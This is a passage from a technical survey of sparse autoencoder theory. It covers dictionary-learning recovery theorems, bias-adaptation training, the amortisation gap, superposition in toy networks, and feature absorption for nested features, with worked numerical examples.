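Arora and colleagues allow more features than dimensions, up to a constant multiple, as long as the dictionary is incoherent. All features must be active about equally often, and each pair must be active together about as often as chance would predict. The non-zero coefficients must average zero, but none can be close to zero. The algorithm alternates between estimating the codes with its current dictionary and changing the dictionary slightly to reduce the reconstruction error. The procedure resembles SAE training, and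 the paper describes how a simple neural circuit could carry it out.

The guarantee requires a warm start, in which every column begins within a small constant times 1/log n of the true column. In 768 dimensions, even a distance of 1/log n means a cosine similarity of about 0.99, while a random direction's cosine similarity with a given feature is about 0.04 in absolute value. From a warm start, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step until it is about √(k/n), and a modified update removes nearly all of what remains. Arora and colleagues also give a separate procedure that finds a warm start from the data. Together, the two procedures provably solve dictionary learning under these conditions, but the theorems don't cover an SAE trained by gradient descent from random weights.

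### Conditions for a unique set of features

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* does without the warm start and analyses a procedure much closer to SAE training. Its model of activations is

X = HV.

Each row of X is the activation vector for one input. Each row of V is one of n features in d dimensions, and n can be larger than d. Each row of H holds the coefficients for one input. The coefficients can't be negative, because the opposite of a feature would usually mean something different. Each row of H must also have length 1, and the data must satisfy four conditions.

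| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| H1, sparsity | At most s features are active on any input, and s stays fixed as n grows. |
| H2, non-degeneracy | A feature's average coefficient on the inputs where it is active does not shrink towards zero as n grows. |
| H3, low co-occurrence | Of the inputs on which one feature is active, the share that also contain any other given feature is far below 1/√n. |
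| V1, incoherence | The cosine similarity between any two features tends to zero as n grows. |

ρ₂ is the largest share in H3 over all pairs of features. A rough calculation shows why a limit on ρ₂ helps. The average of all activation vectors that contain feature i consists of feature i at a substantial strength, plus every other feature with a weight of at most ρ₂. If the features are at right angles and have length 1, the other features together add a vector of length at most ρ₂√n. When ρ₂ is far below 1/√n, this vector is small and the average points almost exactly along feature i.

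Theorem 5.3 makes this kind of argument rigorous without assuming anything about the probabilities with which features appear. By the theorem, the data have a smallest set of features, V. Any other decomposition that satisfies the same conditions either matches V, up to order, scale and a small error, or splits features of V into groups whose weighted sums each point nearly along one original feature. Unlike the results of Spielman and colleagues and of Hillar and Sommer, the theorem doesn't require the number of features to be known in advance.

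Larger SAEs often split a feature, with several specific latents where a smaller SAE has a single general one. But the simplest splits seem to violate the theorem's conditions. Pieces that always appear together violate H3, and near copies of the feature that are active on different inputs violate V1. An SAE that splits features in these ways falls outside the class of decompositions that the theorem compares, so the theorem doesn't establish how its latents relate to the true features.

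H3 also gets stricter as the number of features grows. With 256 features, ρ₂ must be well below 1/16. If a language model had 16 million features, the number of latents in the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, ρ₂ would have to be well below 1/4,000, so no feature could appear on even one in 4,000 of the inputs that contain another feature.

### Training by adjusting the biases

The paper's training method, bias adaptation, directly controls how often each latent is active. The SAE uses the same weights for a latent's encoder and decoder. Gradient descent trains these weights to reduce the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty, while a separate rule sets the biases. Every 50 steps, the rule measures the share of recent inputs on which each latent was active. It lowers the latent's bias if that share is above a target p and raises it if the latent is almost never active.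 This automates what Allen-Zhu and Li did by hand when they raised their threshold during training.

A single target activation frequency suits some features better than others. In controlled experiments, latents learned a feature reliably when they were active about as often as the feature occurred, which the published version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* calls "neuron resonance". The practical version of the method therefore divides the latents into groups with different targets, starting at about 10% of inputs and halving from one group to the next. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, this version matched TopK SAEs on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and its latents were more consistent across training runs. L1 SAEs were more consistent than this version in three of four comparisons. The consistency tests did not measure whether the latents recovered true features.

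Theorem 6.1 proves recovery for a simplified version with one group. It adds several assumptions to the four conditions:

- The entries of every feature are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution.
- All latents share one negative bias, which stays fixed. With Gaussian features, this keeps each latent active on roughly the same share of inputs, p, during the few steps that the theorem covers.
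- Each latent's output is multiplied by a number so small that the latents don't affect one another's training.
- All features occur about equally often, and each is strong on a reasonable share of the inputs that contain it.
- The SAE has enough latents, and p lies between certain limits.

Under these assumptions, training from random starting weights achieves latent recovery in a fixed number of steps. Every feature gets its own latent, and the cosine similarity between the two tends to 1 as the number of features grows.

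In this proof, some latents begin, by chance, slightly more aligned with one feature than with the others. The negative bias lets that difference grow, as the raised threshold did for the neurons in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof.

The limits on p come from the same mechanism. A latent misses most of the inputs that contain its feature if p is too low, and also responds to mixtures of other features if p is too high. For 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three equally strong features on each input, the theorem's limits on p are about 0.004 and 0.025, ignoring constants.

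Because the output scale is tiny, the SAE's latents contribute almost nothing to the output, so it can't reconstruct its input. The theorem is therefore about the directions of the weights, and it doesn't show that an SAE with low reconstruction error has the right directions.

### What the simulations add

One simulation in the paper measured how much co-occurrence the method tolerates. The data had 256 features in 48 dimensions, with 3 active on each input. The SAE had 2,048 latents and a target frequency of 1%. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.946 with it. Recovery fell sharply as ρ₂ approached 1/√256 (about 0.06), the value in condition H3.

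If three features are chosen at random for each input, only about 0.8% of the inputs containing one feature also contain another given feature. Independent features therefore easily satisfy H3, and features must be substantially correlated to violate it. The simulation used small, artificial data and one training method, but it suggests that H3 reflects an actual limit of this method, not just a requirement of the proof.

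The theorem's demand for latents, by contrast, is far greater than what the simulations needed. The paper's formula for the required number is approximately

M ≥ n(1/p)^(1/h²),

where h measures how large a feature's coefficient gets on a reasonable share of its inputs. If s features are active with equal strength, each coefficient is 1/√s, so 1/h² equals s. For n = 384, p = 0.01 and s = 3, the formula gives

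384 × 100³ ≈ 4 × 10⁸ latents.

The experiments with 384 features used at most 3n latents, or 1,152. The formula's number is more than 300,000 times larger.

The number also grows exponentially with s. With 20 equally strong features on each input, the proof would require 10⁴⁰ latents per feature. Unequal strengths reduce this number a lot. If a feature's coefficient is above 1/2 on a fixed share of its inputs, 1/h² is at most 4 however many weaker features are present. But at p = 0.01, the formula would still require up to 100 million latents per feature.

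The paper attributes the gap to the tiny output scale. In a real SAE, once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction already includes that feature. The remaining error no longer pushes other latents to learn it, so they can learn something else. In the theorem, each latent trains as if the others were absent, so many can learn the same feature, and only a huge number of random starts ensures that every feature is learned. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the theorem that SAEs of a practical size can recover features. But they only cover the settings tested, and proving recovery for interacting latents remains an open problem.

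### SAEs with fewer latents than there are features

The results so far assume that the dictionary is big enough to hold all the features. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, and an SAE may well have too few latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that a dictionary that is too small can still recover the most common features.

The result assumes that every representation is a sum of at most K fixed directions with non-negative coefficients, and that the directions are different enough for the coefficients to be recoverable. If the inputs cover the possible combinations of features well enough, a dictionary with fewer directions than the true set must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once to describe every input exactly. A dictionary of any size that always uses fewer than K directions can't describe every input.

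If a dictionary's number of columns, m, is smaller than the number of features, perfect reconstruction is generally impossible. Peng and colleagues therefore consider every m-column dictionary whose reconstruction error, using at most K columns per input, is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. They add up the frequencies of all features except the m most common. Any feature whose frequency exceeds this total by a large enough constant factor has a closely matching column in every such dictionary. The theorem's only condition on co-occurrence is that each feature is sometimes active without each of the others, which is much weaker than H3.

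The theorem can guarantee recovery of only a small number of features. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers on the order of √m features, where m is the number of latents. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, that is about 360 multiplied by an unknown constant. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features in their simulations.

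The theory also predicts that if small SAEs recover common features, larger SAEs trained on the same data should contain those features too. In tests on two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the decoder columns in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their columns. For principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was at most 15%. This persistence would be expected if the true features exist, but other stable structure in the data could also lead different SAEs to the same directions.

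The recovery theorems differ in how much they allow and in what has to find the directions.

| Result | Can features outnumber dimensions? | Noise or error | What recovers the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | yes | none | any exact decomposition of the right size and sparsity |
| Spielman and colleagues | no | none | a series of small optimisation problems |
| Arora and colleagues | yes, by a constant factor | some noise in the data | alternating updates from a warm start |
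| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | yes | none in the data | simplified SAE training with a huge number of latents |
| Peng and colleagues | yes | some reconstruction error | any dictionary with a nearly optimal error |

### Right directions, wrong codes

Someone who uses an SAE to interpret a model usually reads its codes, meaning which latents are active on an input and how strongly. Correct decoder columns don't guarantee correct codes, because the encoder computes the codes in a single step, whereas a sparse coding algorithm solves an optimisation problem for every input.

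A ReLU encoder with one latent per atom can't find the right codes for the three atoms in the plane, even if each input is just one atom at some positive strength. The latent for m₃ must stay at zero when the input is m₁ or m₂ at any strength, so its weighted sum can't increase along either atom and its bias can't be positive. Since m₃ = 0.6m₁ + 0.8m₂, the weighted sum can't increase along m₃ either, and the latent never turns on. An algorithm that tried each atom in turn would find the right code. So would a TopK encoder with k = 1, because it compares the latents and keeps only the largest.

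O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder with one linear map followed by a non-linearity must get some codes wrong under three conditions. The features outnumber the dimensions, inputs can contain two or more features, and the directions are different enough for an ideal algorithm to recover every code. They call the encoder's shortfall relative to the ideal algorithm the amortisation gap, because the encoder spreads the work of solving many separate problems over one training run. The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code, so it doesn't rule out good approximations or contradict proofs that the decoder columns are right.

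To see how much the gap matters, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They scored the learned codes by pairing them with the true ones and averaging the correlations. When every method was given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the SAE by more than 10% on the codes and by about 10% on the dictionary. A weak encoder can also make the learned directions less accurate, because training adjusts the decoder to fit whatever codes the encoder produces. The gap in predicting codes was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

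O'Neill and colleagues also trained the encoders on a layer of GPT-2. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, and a second copy used the explanation to predict where the latent would be active. The median score for these predictions was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and around 0.6 for both the standard SAE and sparse coding. This shows that a more powerful encoder need not make latents harder to interpret, but it isn't evidence that the latents match true features. Sparse coding did best on artificial data but no better than the SAE here, although O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimised it for this scale.

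*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) examines whether two SAEs trained on the same data agree with each other. It proves that they can disagree even if they share a dictionary. For some dictionaries, given any encoder that uses all the columns, there is another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. The earlier example of a TopK SAE that could use either one latent or two for the same activation vector is a simple case.

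A second theorem gives three conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the codes. Both SAEs must reconstruct almost every input closely. Their latents must appear in varied enough combinations and strengths. Finally, for any two inputs, the decoder columns of all the latents active on either input must be nearly at right angles to one another. Nelson and colleagues call this last condition an approximate restricted isometry property. It covers only the combinations of columns that occur, rather than every possible combination as in the classical version, so researchers can estimate it for a trained SAE.

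Their experiments on artificial data clearly separate the two kinds of agreement. They built 768-dimensional vectors from 4,096 random directions, using both positive and negative coefficients, and trained SAEs whose latents could also be positive or negative.

| Codes computed by | Average cosine similarity of matched columns in two runs | Share of active latents common to both runs |
|---|---|---|
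| the SAE's own encoder | 0.935 | 49% |
| a step-by-step sparse coding algorithm, with the same dictionaries | 0.935 | 91% |
| a five-step encoder, trained with a penalty on columns far from right angles | 0.999 | 99.7% |

The last column gives, for each input, the fraction of latents active in either run that were active in both. In the first row, the two runs had learned almost the same dictionary, but about half of the active latents were active in only one run. A better way of computing the codes removed most of this difference.

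The improvement didn't carry over to a language model. On activations from Pythia-160M, the SAEs with signed latents and the ordinary encoder had an average column similarity of 0.87 and shared 63% of their active latents. With the five-step encoder and the penalty, these figures fell to 0.80 and 38%, even though this version had the best reconstruction of all those tested. Nelson and colleagues think the best solution is hard to find through training. Another possible explanation is that the artificial data were sparse sums of fixed directions, while a language model's activations may only approximate such sums. The results are consistent with both explanations.

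Agreement between runs is also weaker than latent recovery, since two SAEs can agree on wrong directions. Nelson and colleagues treat agreement as a minimum requirement. If two runs learn different directions, at least one must be wrong.

### What all these theorems take for granted

The proofs that an SAE or a similar method recovers true directions all assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. None derives this form from how the network was trained.

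If a layer were just a linear map of inputs that obey the sparse coding model, its activations would also be sparse sums of directions. In an example Hillar and Sommer describe, sparse coding applied to randomly compressed patches of photographs gave dictionary columns that looked like noise, but the codes were essentially those of the original patches. The compression had turned sparse sums of the original patterns into sparse sums of new directions. A layer with a ReLU and biases need not preserve this form, as the earlier example of one atom at two strengths showed.

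*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) comes closest to deriving the premise. In its model, hidden variables z determine each input through an invertible function, which can be highly non-linear. Each label also gets a score, which is a weighted sum of these variables, and softmax turns the scores into label probabilities, as it does in language models. A network turns the input into a layer of activations, and a final linear step predicts the label from them.

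Zhou and Klindt prove that if the layer has enough dimensions, every network with the lowest possible prediction loss undoes the non-linear function. The part of its activations that affects the prediction equals Az for some fixed matrix A. If z is sparse, this part is a sparse sum of the columns of A. They also assume that the labels depend on z through a smaller set of measurements that satisfies the spark condition. A then satisfies the spark condition too, so a sparse coding algorithm given A can recover z exactly.

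This theorem derives the premise from the training objective, but it describes the lowest possible loss, not what gradient descent reaches, and it covers only the layer that feeds the final prediction. The activations may also contain a part that the prediction ignores. This part can be any function of z, and an SAE trains on it too. If the layer has too few dimensions, the best network is generally non-linear in z, although Zhou and Klindt prove this only for variables that can all be non-zero at once.

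The result still assumes linearity, but in the scores behind the labels instead of the activations: those scores must be linear in the hidden variables. It also assumes that z is sparse. Finding A from the activations alone is harder than using a known A. In a simulation with one active variable per input, codes from dictionary learning had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables, and the correlation fell as more variables became active.

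## Can the two kinds of theorem be joined?

The neuron theorems are about the network that training produces, while the recovery theorems assume activations that are already sparse sums of fixed directions. Joining them requires showing that the trained network's activations have this form. The easiest place to try is the hidden layer that Allen-Zhu and Li analysed, because they prove which atoms its neurons respond to. They did not fit an SAE to it, so the argument below is an unpublished derivation from the published theorems.

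### What a sparse autoencoder would see

Suppose a neuron has learned only atom j, and its weights have a component α along that atom. For the neurons that are certain to learn an atom, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that α ends up at least 2√k times the threshold b. An atom's smallest non-zero coefficient is 1/√k, so whenever the atom appears, it adds at least 2b to the neuron's weighted sum or subtracts at least 2b from it. If it adds, the neuron's output is about

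α|z_j| − b,

which is at least b. If it subtracts, the neuron stays off and its mirror image produces the same output instead.

When the atom is absent, only the dense mixture and the input noise are left. With d = 10,000, k = 28 and α = 1, the threshold can be at most 0.094. The mixture typically contributes about 0.003, and noise of length 1 about 0.01. A neuron with one atom therefore fires almost exactly when that atom is present with the right sign.

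All the neurons that learned atom j switch on together. If u_j is the pattern of activity they produce, the hidden vector is approximately

h ≈ Σ c_j u_j,

summed over the active atoms, where c_j grows with the size of z_j. Each atom has one pattern for each sign, so there are 2d patterns, of which about k are active on any input. This is close to the form that the recovery theorems need, with the patterns as the true features.

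One source of error is that neurons with the same atom can have different components along it. Subtracting the same b from each then changes the ratios between their activities as the atom's coefficient grows. The effect is usually small. For example, if b = 0.2 and two neurons have components 1 and 2, their activity is (0.3, 0.8) when the coefficient is 0.5 and (0.8, 1.8) when it is 1. These two activity patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.998.

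### Four atoms and six neurons

Neurons that carry two atoms cause a larger error. Suppose there are four atoms at right angles and six neurons, A to F, with b = 0.2 and every learned component equal to 1. Neuron A has atom 1, C has atom 2 and D has atom 3. Neurons E and F both have atom 4, and B has both atom 1 and atom 2. For positive coefficients, the patterns are

u₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
u₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
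u₃ = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
u₄ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1),

and an atom with coefficient z contributes its pattern times z − 0.2. The table leaves out the mirror images.

| Active atoms | Actual activity of A to F | Sum of the patterns |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 1, z₄ = 0.5 | (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3) | the same |
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0.5 | (0.8, 1.3, 0.3, 0, 0, 0) | (0.8, 1.1, 0.3, 0, 0, 0) |
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = −0.5 | (0.8, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

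In the second row, neuron B subtracts its threshold once, but the two patterns subtract it once each, so their sum is too low by exactly b. In the third row, the two atoms push B in opposite directions and partly cancel, which makes the error 0.5. Coefficients are equally likely to be positive or negative, so when both atoms are present, each case occurs about half the time.

The two atoms are seldom active together, however. If one of B's atoms is active, the other is active with probability about k/d, or roughly 1 in 360 when d = 10,000 and k = 28. Even if every neuron that learned an atom had learned two, only about 0.3% of the active neurons would be wrong on a typical input.

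### Checking the conditions for recovery

The hidden layer is thus nearly a sparse sum of patterns. We next check whether it meets the conditions in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. The number of features, n, is 2d here.

| Condition | In this hidden layer | With d = 10,000 and k = 28 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: a fixed limit on active features | about k patterns, where k = d^0.36 | 28 | no |
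| H2: average coefficients that don't shrink | about 1/√k, once the vector is scaled to length 1 | 0.19 | no |
| H3: co-occurrence far below 1/√n | about k/2d | 0.0014, against a limit of 0.0071 | yes |
| V1: incoherence | cosine similarity 0 unless two atoms share a neuron | depends on the sharing | if few neurons are shared |
| Gaussian features (for the training theorem) | patterns that are mostly zeros | – | no |

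Low co-occurrence holds because the atoms are independent and k is well below √d.

Incoherence depends on how many neurons each atom has. In the example, u₁ and u₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because each covers two neurons and they share one. If each covered ten neurons and they still shared one, the similarity would be 0.1. The counts in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof imply that hardly any pair of atoms shares more than one neuron, and that the number of neurons per atom grows with d, though extremely slowly. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest thinking of c₀, which sets the number of surplus neurons, as 0.0001. At that value, the proof guarantees little more than one neuron per atom for any realistic d. Still, each atom has at least one neuron to itself, so no pattern is a weighted sum of the others, and the patterns meet Hillar and Sommer's spark condition even where incoherence is doubtful.

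H1 and H2 both fail because the coefficients shrink as k grows. When k patterns of similar strength make up a vector of length 1, each has a coefficient of about 1/√k. The network's weakness to attack requires k to grow, but neuron alignment doesn't seem to require this, since the dense mixture is smaller when k is smaller. A version of the alignment result with fixed k therefore looks plausible.

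The failures of H1 and H2 do little harm to the basic argument for identifiability, which averages all the activation vectors that contain a given feature. If the patterns are at right angles to each other and have length 1, the other patterns' contribution to the average is k/√(2d) times as long as the given pattern's, or about 0.2 times in the running example. The average's cosine similarity with the given pattern is therefore about 0.98. Subtracting the average of all the activation vectors, much as an SAE can do with its decoder bias, would remove most of the other patterns' contribution.

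The training theorem is harder to apply because it requires each feature to be strong on a reasonable share of the inputs that contain it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, an atom's mean squared coefficient is about 1/d, so the atom can be at full strength in only about one in k of its appearances. With 28 equally strong patterns and a bias that keeps each latent active on 1% of inputs, the theorem's width condition requires about 10³³ latents per pattern. That is fewer than the rougher formula given earlier implies, but still far too many. The simulations in the paper suggest that most of that number probably comes from the proof's assumption that latents don't affect one another, but the theorem can't be applied without it.

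The lack of Gaussian features looks less serious. The simplified training method starts from latents in uniformly random directions, and its updates depend only on inner products. Rotating all the activation vectors would therefore rotate the learned latents in the same way and change nothing else, so it doesn't matter that the patterns lie along a few neurons' axes. Only their lengths and the angles between them affect the method, and patterns at right angles are easier to tell apart than random ones. The existing proof relies on Gaussian entries, though, and would need rewriting.

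Spielman and colleagues' older theorem comes closer on sparsity because its limit on active features allows k = d^0.36. But it requires exact sums and doesn't concern SAE training.

So the theorems don't chain, even in this case. Most of the obstacles look technical, since they come from how the proofs work and don't suggest that an SAE would fail on this layer.

### More neurons than atoms

Even without these obstacles, the combined theorem would cover a layer on which an SAE is hardly needed. Allen-Zhu and Li's network has more neurons than atoms, and inspecting the neurons one at a time would reveal every atom. The extension to incoherent dictionaries doesn't change this. Such a dictionary can have more atoms than the input has dimensions, but giving every atom its own neuron still requires at least as many neurons as atoms.

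A defender of SAEs could reply that an SAE would still improve on the layer's neurons. In the example, it could replace the duplicate neurons E and F with one latent and separate the two atoms that B mixes. Sparsity favours both changes. When atom 1 appears alone at full strength, A and B are both at 0.8. One latent along u₁ can reconstruct this with a value of 1.13, while two latents along the neurons' own axes need values that add up to 1.6. An SAE would also ignore the neurons that learned nothing, which are nearly all the neurons when d is very large.

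These gains are real, because the result is a shorter list of units that each respond to one atom. But someone who can read the weights could get much of the same benefit by grouping neurons whose weights point the same way. Success here also wouldn't show that an SAE can find directions that no single neuron displays, and finding those is the main reason to use one on a language model.

### Fewer neurons than features

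Researchers usually use SAEs because they expect a layer to have many more features than neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that the features then can't each have their own neuron, so some neurons have to respond to several.

The standard example is the small network from Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition*:

h = Wx
y = ReLU(Wᵀh + c)

The input x lists the values of n features. The hidden layer h has m entries, with m smaller than n, and c is a list of biases. Training adjusts W and c to make y close to x. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer.

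When five features share two dimensions, their directions can form a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart and a cosine similarity of 0.31. *Math for AI safety* (2026) works out the interference. If two neighbouring features both have the value 1, reading along either direction gives 1.31 instead of 1. If only one feature is active, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two opposite features read −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 brings the 0.31 readings to zero too, but lowers the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69. The bias works much like the threshold in Allen-Zhu and Li's network and has a similar drawback.

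Two features with non-negative values can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, which reduces errors when the features are rare. A ReLU recovers either feature perfectly when it appears alone, so errors occur only when both appear. If each feature appears independently with probability p, this happens with probability p². If the network dropped one of the features instead, it would make an error every time that feature appeared, which has probability p. At p = 0.01, errors are a hundred times less frequent when the features share a dimension.

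Some combinations can still be lost completely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the example of three features in a plane, 120° apart. The ReLU recovers any one of them exactly when it appears alone, but when all three are present with the same strength, their directions cancel and h is zero. No decoder or SAE could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

The recovery theorems assume that the hidden vector is a sparse sum of fixed directions. This is exactly true in this network, because h = Wx has no bias or ReLU. But the hidden neurons do not align with the dictionary atoms. A neuron's incoming weights form a row of W, and in the pentagon, a neuron that lies along one feature's direction has the weights (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). Its cosine similarity with that feature's atom, here an axis of the input, is only 0.63. If 10,000 features had weights of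 similar size, the similarity would be about 0.01 for each. Training does not favor better alignment, because rotating all the directions together leaves every output unchanged.

A toy network also shows what an SAE can add in this setting. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of systems that compress the same n features into m neurons in different ways. They derive that, for independent random compressions, standard measures of similarity between the two systems' activations are roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. Two systems with identical features would score only about 0.1 if they had ten times as many features as neurons. Liu and colleagues then trained TopK SAEs to recover the known features. The similarity between one system's recovered features and the other's activations was close to 1 as long as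 the features were sparse enough for the layer's width. SAEs trained without access to the features restored part of the lost similarity. However, the activations in these tests were constructed as linear sums of sparse features.

### Does training produce superposition?

A joint theorem for this regime would first have to show that training leads a network to represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed this by experiment in small networks. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, tested this on a much larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features and an average of 50 active at once. At every width they tried, the trained network represented more features than it had dimensions.

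They also found that a narrow network doesn't represent every feature weakly. It gives some features directions of substantial length and shrinks the rest almost to nothing, even when all the features are equally common. As the layer gets wider, it represents more of them, until at a critical width it represents all of them. Guo and colleagues estimate that this width is proportional to

E log(n/E),

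where E is the average number of active features. For their main setting, this is about 265 times an unknown constant. When some features are more common than others, the common ones are more likely to get a direction. An SAE trained on a layer below the critical width can't recover the missing features, because the activations contain almost no trace of them.

The estimate matches the trained networks well, but it is not a proof, because it relies on an approximation in which the represented features overlap like random directions. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) do prove that overlapping directions can be better. They replace the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and leave out the bias. Each of the n features is active with probability p and, when active, is equally likely to be positive or negative.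 They measure how far the network's loss can fall below that of a network that always outputs zero.

If the directions are at right angles, the greatest possible reduction is proportional to pm, where m is the number of hidden dimensions. A linear network can do no better, even with overlapping directions. If the activation raises its input to the power q and the data are sparse enough, overlapping directions raise the reduction to the order of pmᵠ. With a cubic activation and 10 dimensions, the reduction rises from 10p to 1,000p, ignoring constants. The upper and lower bounds match when p is below about 1/mᵠ and there are more than mᵠ features.

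This shows that the best weights use superposition, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* has the same limitation. It calculates that in a toy model with a quadratic loss, sharing dimensions can be optimal only if the features' kurtosis is above 3. For a feature with mean zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power. A feature that is ±1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing can be optimal in this model only if such features are active less than a third of the time.

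All of these models only store and return features, whereas a language model's layers also compute new ones. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input feature with fewer neurons than features, and it learned to share neurons among them. But a shortage of neurons doesn't always lead to sharing. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a network with fewer than 100 neurons had to compute a function of each of 100 features. Trained on the usual squared error, it learned half of them perfectly and ignored the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried had the same effect. Language models train on a different loss, based on the probability they give to the correct next word,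 so neither result applies directly to them.

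## What does a sparse autoencoder recover when features are rare, correlated or nested?

The theorems about neurons, and most of those about recovery, assume that features occur nearly independently and about equally often. But in language, a few words are very common and most are rare, related concepts tend to appear together, and some concepts imply others. This last kind of relationship, nesting, violates the low co-occurrence condition H3. For example, every input with the collie feature also has the dog feature, because a collie is a dog.

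Most studies of rare, correlated or nested features still assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. They change only how often the features occur and in which combinations. Because the features are directions by assumption, an SAE's failure in such a study must have another cause.

### Features that cancel or fade

An SAE can fail to recover even independent features if too many are active at once. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an SAE with shared encoder and decoder weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty. They assume that features sharing dimensions point away from each other, in opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Under this assumption, they prove that an SAE whose latents point along the true directions has the lowest possible reconstruction error, but the values of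 those latents can still differ from the true feature values.

In Cui and colleagues' first example, a layer stores three features in two numbers. Feature 1 has its own dimension, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other. If the features have the values (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2) and the latents are (0.5, 0.2, 0). Feature 2, the strongest, now looks weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 has disappeared. They call these effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing.

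The layer loses the information here before it reaches the SAE, because any values of features 2 and 3 that differ by 0.2 produce the same activation vector. In the second example, the SAE adds an error of its own. Three features point 120° apart in a plane and have the values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). Equal amounts of all three cancel, so the layer removes 0.3 from each, and the sparsest non-negative code that fits the activation vector is (0.4, 0.2, 0). The SAE's latents are (0.3, 0, 0). The second feature is missing because the SAE's encoder takes only one step, which is another case of the amortisation gap.

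Both effects disappear if features are so rare that no two are ever active together. Cui and colleagues prove that, in this limit, an SAE with one latent per feature has the true directions as its only optimal solution, up to reordering, and reads every feature correctly. Realistic data are far from this limit. If features are independent and an average of 20 are active per input, fewer than one input in ten million has exactly one active feature. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that many features share. This made latents easier to interpret in their experiments, but it can't restore information that the layer has lost.

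### Nested features and absorption

Nested features can lead an SAE to learn the wrong directions even when the layer preserves all the information about them. Suppose the dog feature points along (1, 0) and the collie feature along (0, 1). A text about a dog that isn't a collie has the activation vector (1, 0), and a text about a collie has (1, 1). Two dictionaries can reconstruct both vectors exactly.

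| | True directions | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| First latent's column | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second latent's column | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Latents on another dog | first at 1 | first at 1 |
| Latents on a collie | both at 1 | second at 1.41 |
| Sum of latents on a collie | 2 | 1.41 |

The alternative uses fewer latents and has a lower L1 penalty, so training pushes the autoencoder toward it. Its first latent appears to detect dogs but stays off for every collie. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the collie latent has absorbed part of the dog feature. Using the first latent to find texts about dogs would miss those about collies, and the reconstruction error would not reveal the omission.

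In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), Dorrell shows that this is a general property of the training objective. The paper makes no assumption about how the data arose. It derives conditions that any dictionary must satisfy if no small change can improve it, when the loss combines reconstruction error with an L1 penalty and the latents can't be negative. A simplified version of the argument starts from the true directions and moves a little of the dog direction into the collie column:

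d_collie → d_collie + ε d_dog
f_dog → f_dog − ε f_collie

Here d is a decoder column, f is a latent's value and ε is a small positive number. The two changes cancel in the reconstruction. After we rescale the collie column to length 1, the penalty is lower by about ε(1 − c)f_collie, where c is the cosine similarity between the two columns. The change works as long as f_dog doesn't fall below zero, which holds if the dog feature always has some minimum strength relative to the collie feature. The true dictionary is therefore not a local optimum. If collies sometimes appeared without the dog feature, the same change would make the reconstruction of those inputs worse.

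Latents that are never active together always satisfy Dorrell's conditions, so the objective tends to replace a hierarchy with mutually exclusive latents. In absorption, one latent represents collies and another represents all other dogs. In feature splitting, each breed has its own latent and none represents dogs in general. The analysis assumes the best possible code for each input, which an SAE's encoder only approximates. It also relies on the L1 penalty, which TopK SAEs don't have, although their limit on active latents also favors using one latent instead of two.

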